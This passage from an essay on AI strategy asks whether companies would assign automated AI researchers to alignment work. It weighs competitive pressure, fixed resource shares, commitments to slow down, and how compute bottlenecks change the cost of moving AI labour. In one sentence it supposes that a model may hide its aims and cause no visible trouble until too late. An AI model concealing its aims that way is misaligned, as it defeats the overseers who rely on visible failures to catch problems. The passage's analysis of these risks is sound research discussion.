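Dickens doubts that companies would put their automated researchers to work on alignment. Most of their human researchers work on capability, and he sees no reason to expect a different division of AI labour. The leading company would have a competitor a few months behind it, so it could always argue that switching would risk its lead.

One commenter replied that alignment may not need a larger share. If a company keeps giving it 5% of resources, alignment labour grows along with everything else. With 100 times today's labour, that 5% would be five times the company's entire present research workforce. Dickens agreed that this might be enough but thought capability would probably outpace alignment. Others argued that companies have a commercial motive to work on alignment, because customers want systems that resist malicious instructions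 and make reliable decisions. That motive would fund work on failures customers notice, but a model that hides its aims may cause no visible trouble until it is too late.

Recent promises to slow down face the same competitive pressure. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to any coordinated slowdown. Amodei also wrote that the benefit depends on using the extra time well, which a compute bottleneck does not ensure.

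However, a compute bottleneck would let a company move AI labour to alignment with less slowdown in capability research. In the formula with 100 times the labour and ρ = −0.4, moving half the AI workers from capability to alignment slows capability research by only 10%. The slowdown would be 29% in the Cobb-Douglas case and 48% with a σ of 2.58. But at ρ = −0.4, giving up a tenth of the experiments slows capability research by 9%. A company short of compute would therefore have good reason to give alignment research plenty of AI labour but few experiments, which suits alignment work that doesn't need many.

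A company gives up more by moving AI labour to alignment than these figures suggest if the AI workers occupy many chips, because it could instead shut them down and use the chips for capability experiments. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* proposes that companies commit a fixed percentage of their compute to automated safety research, or let safety researchers use each new model for a month before capability researchers get it. Only the first proposal would reserve compute for alignment experiments that need large models, since early access would mainly give alignment a head start in labour.
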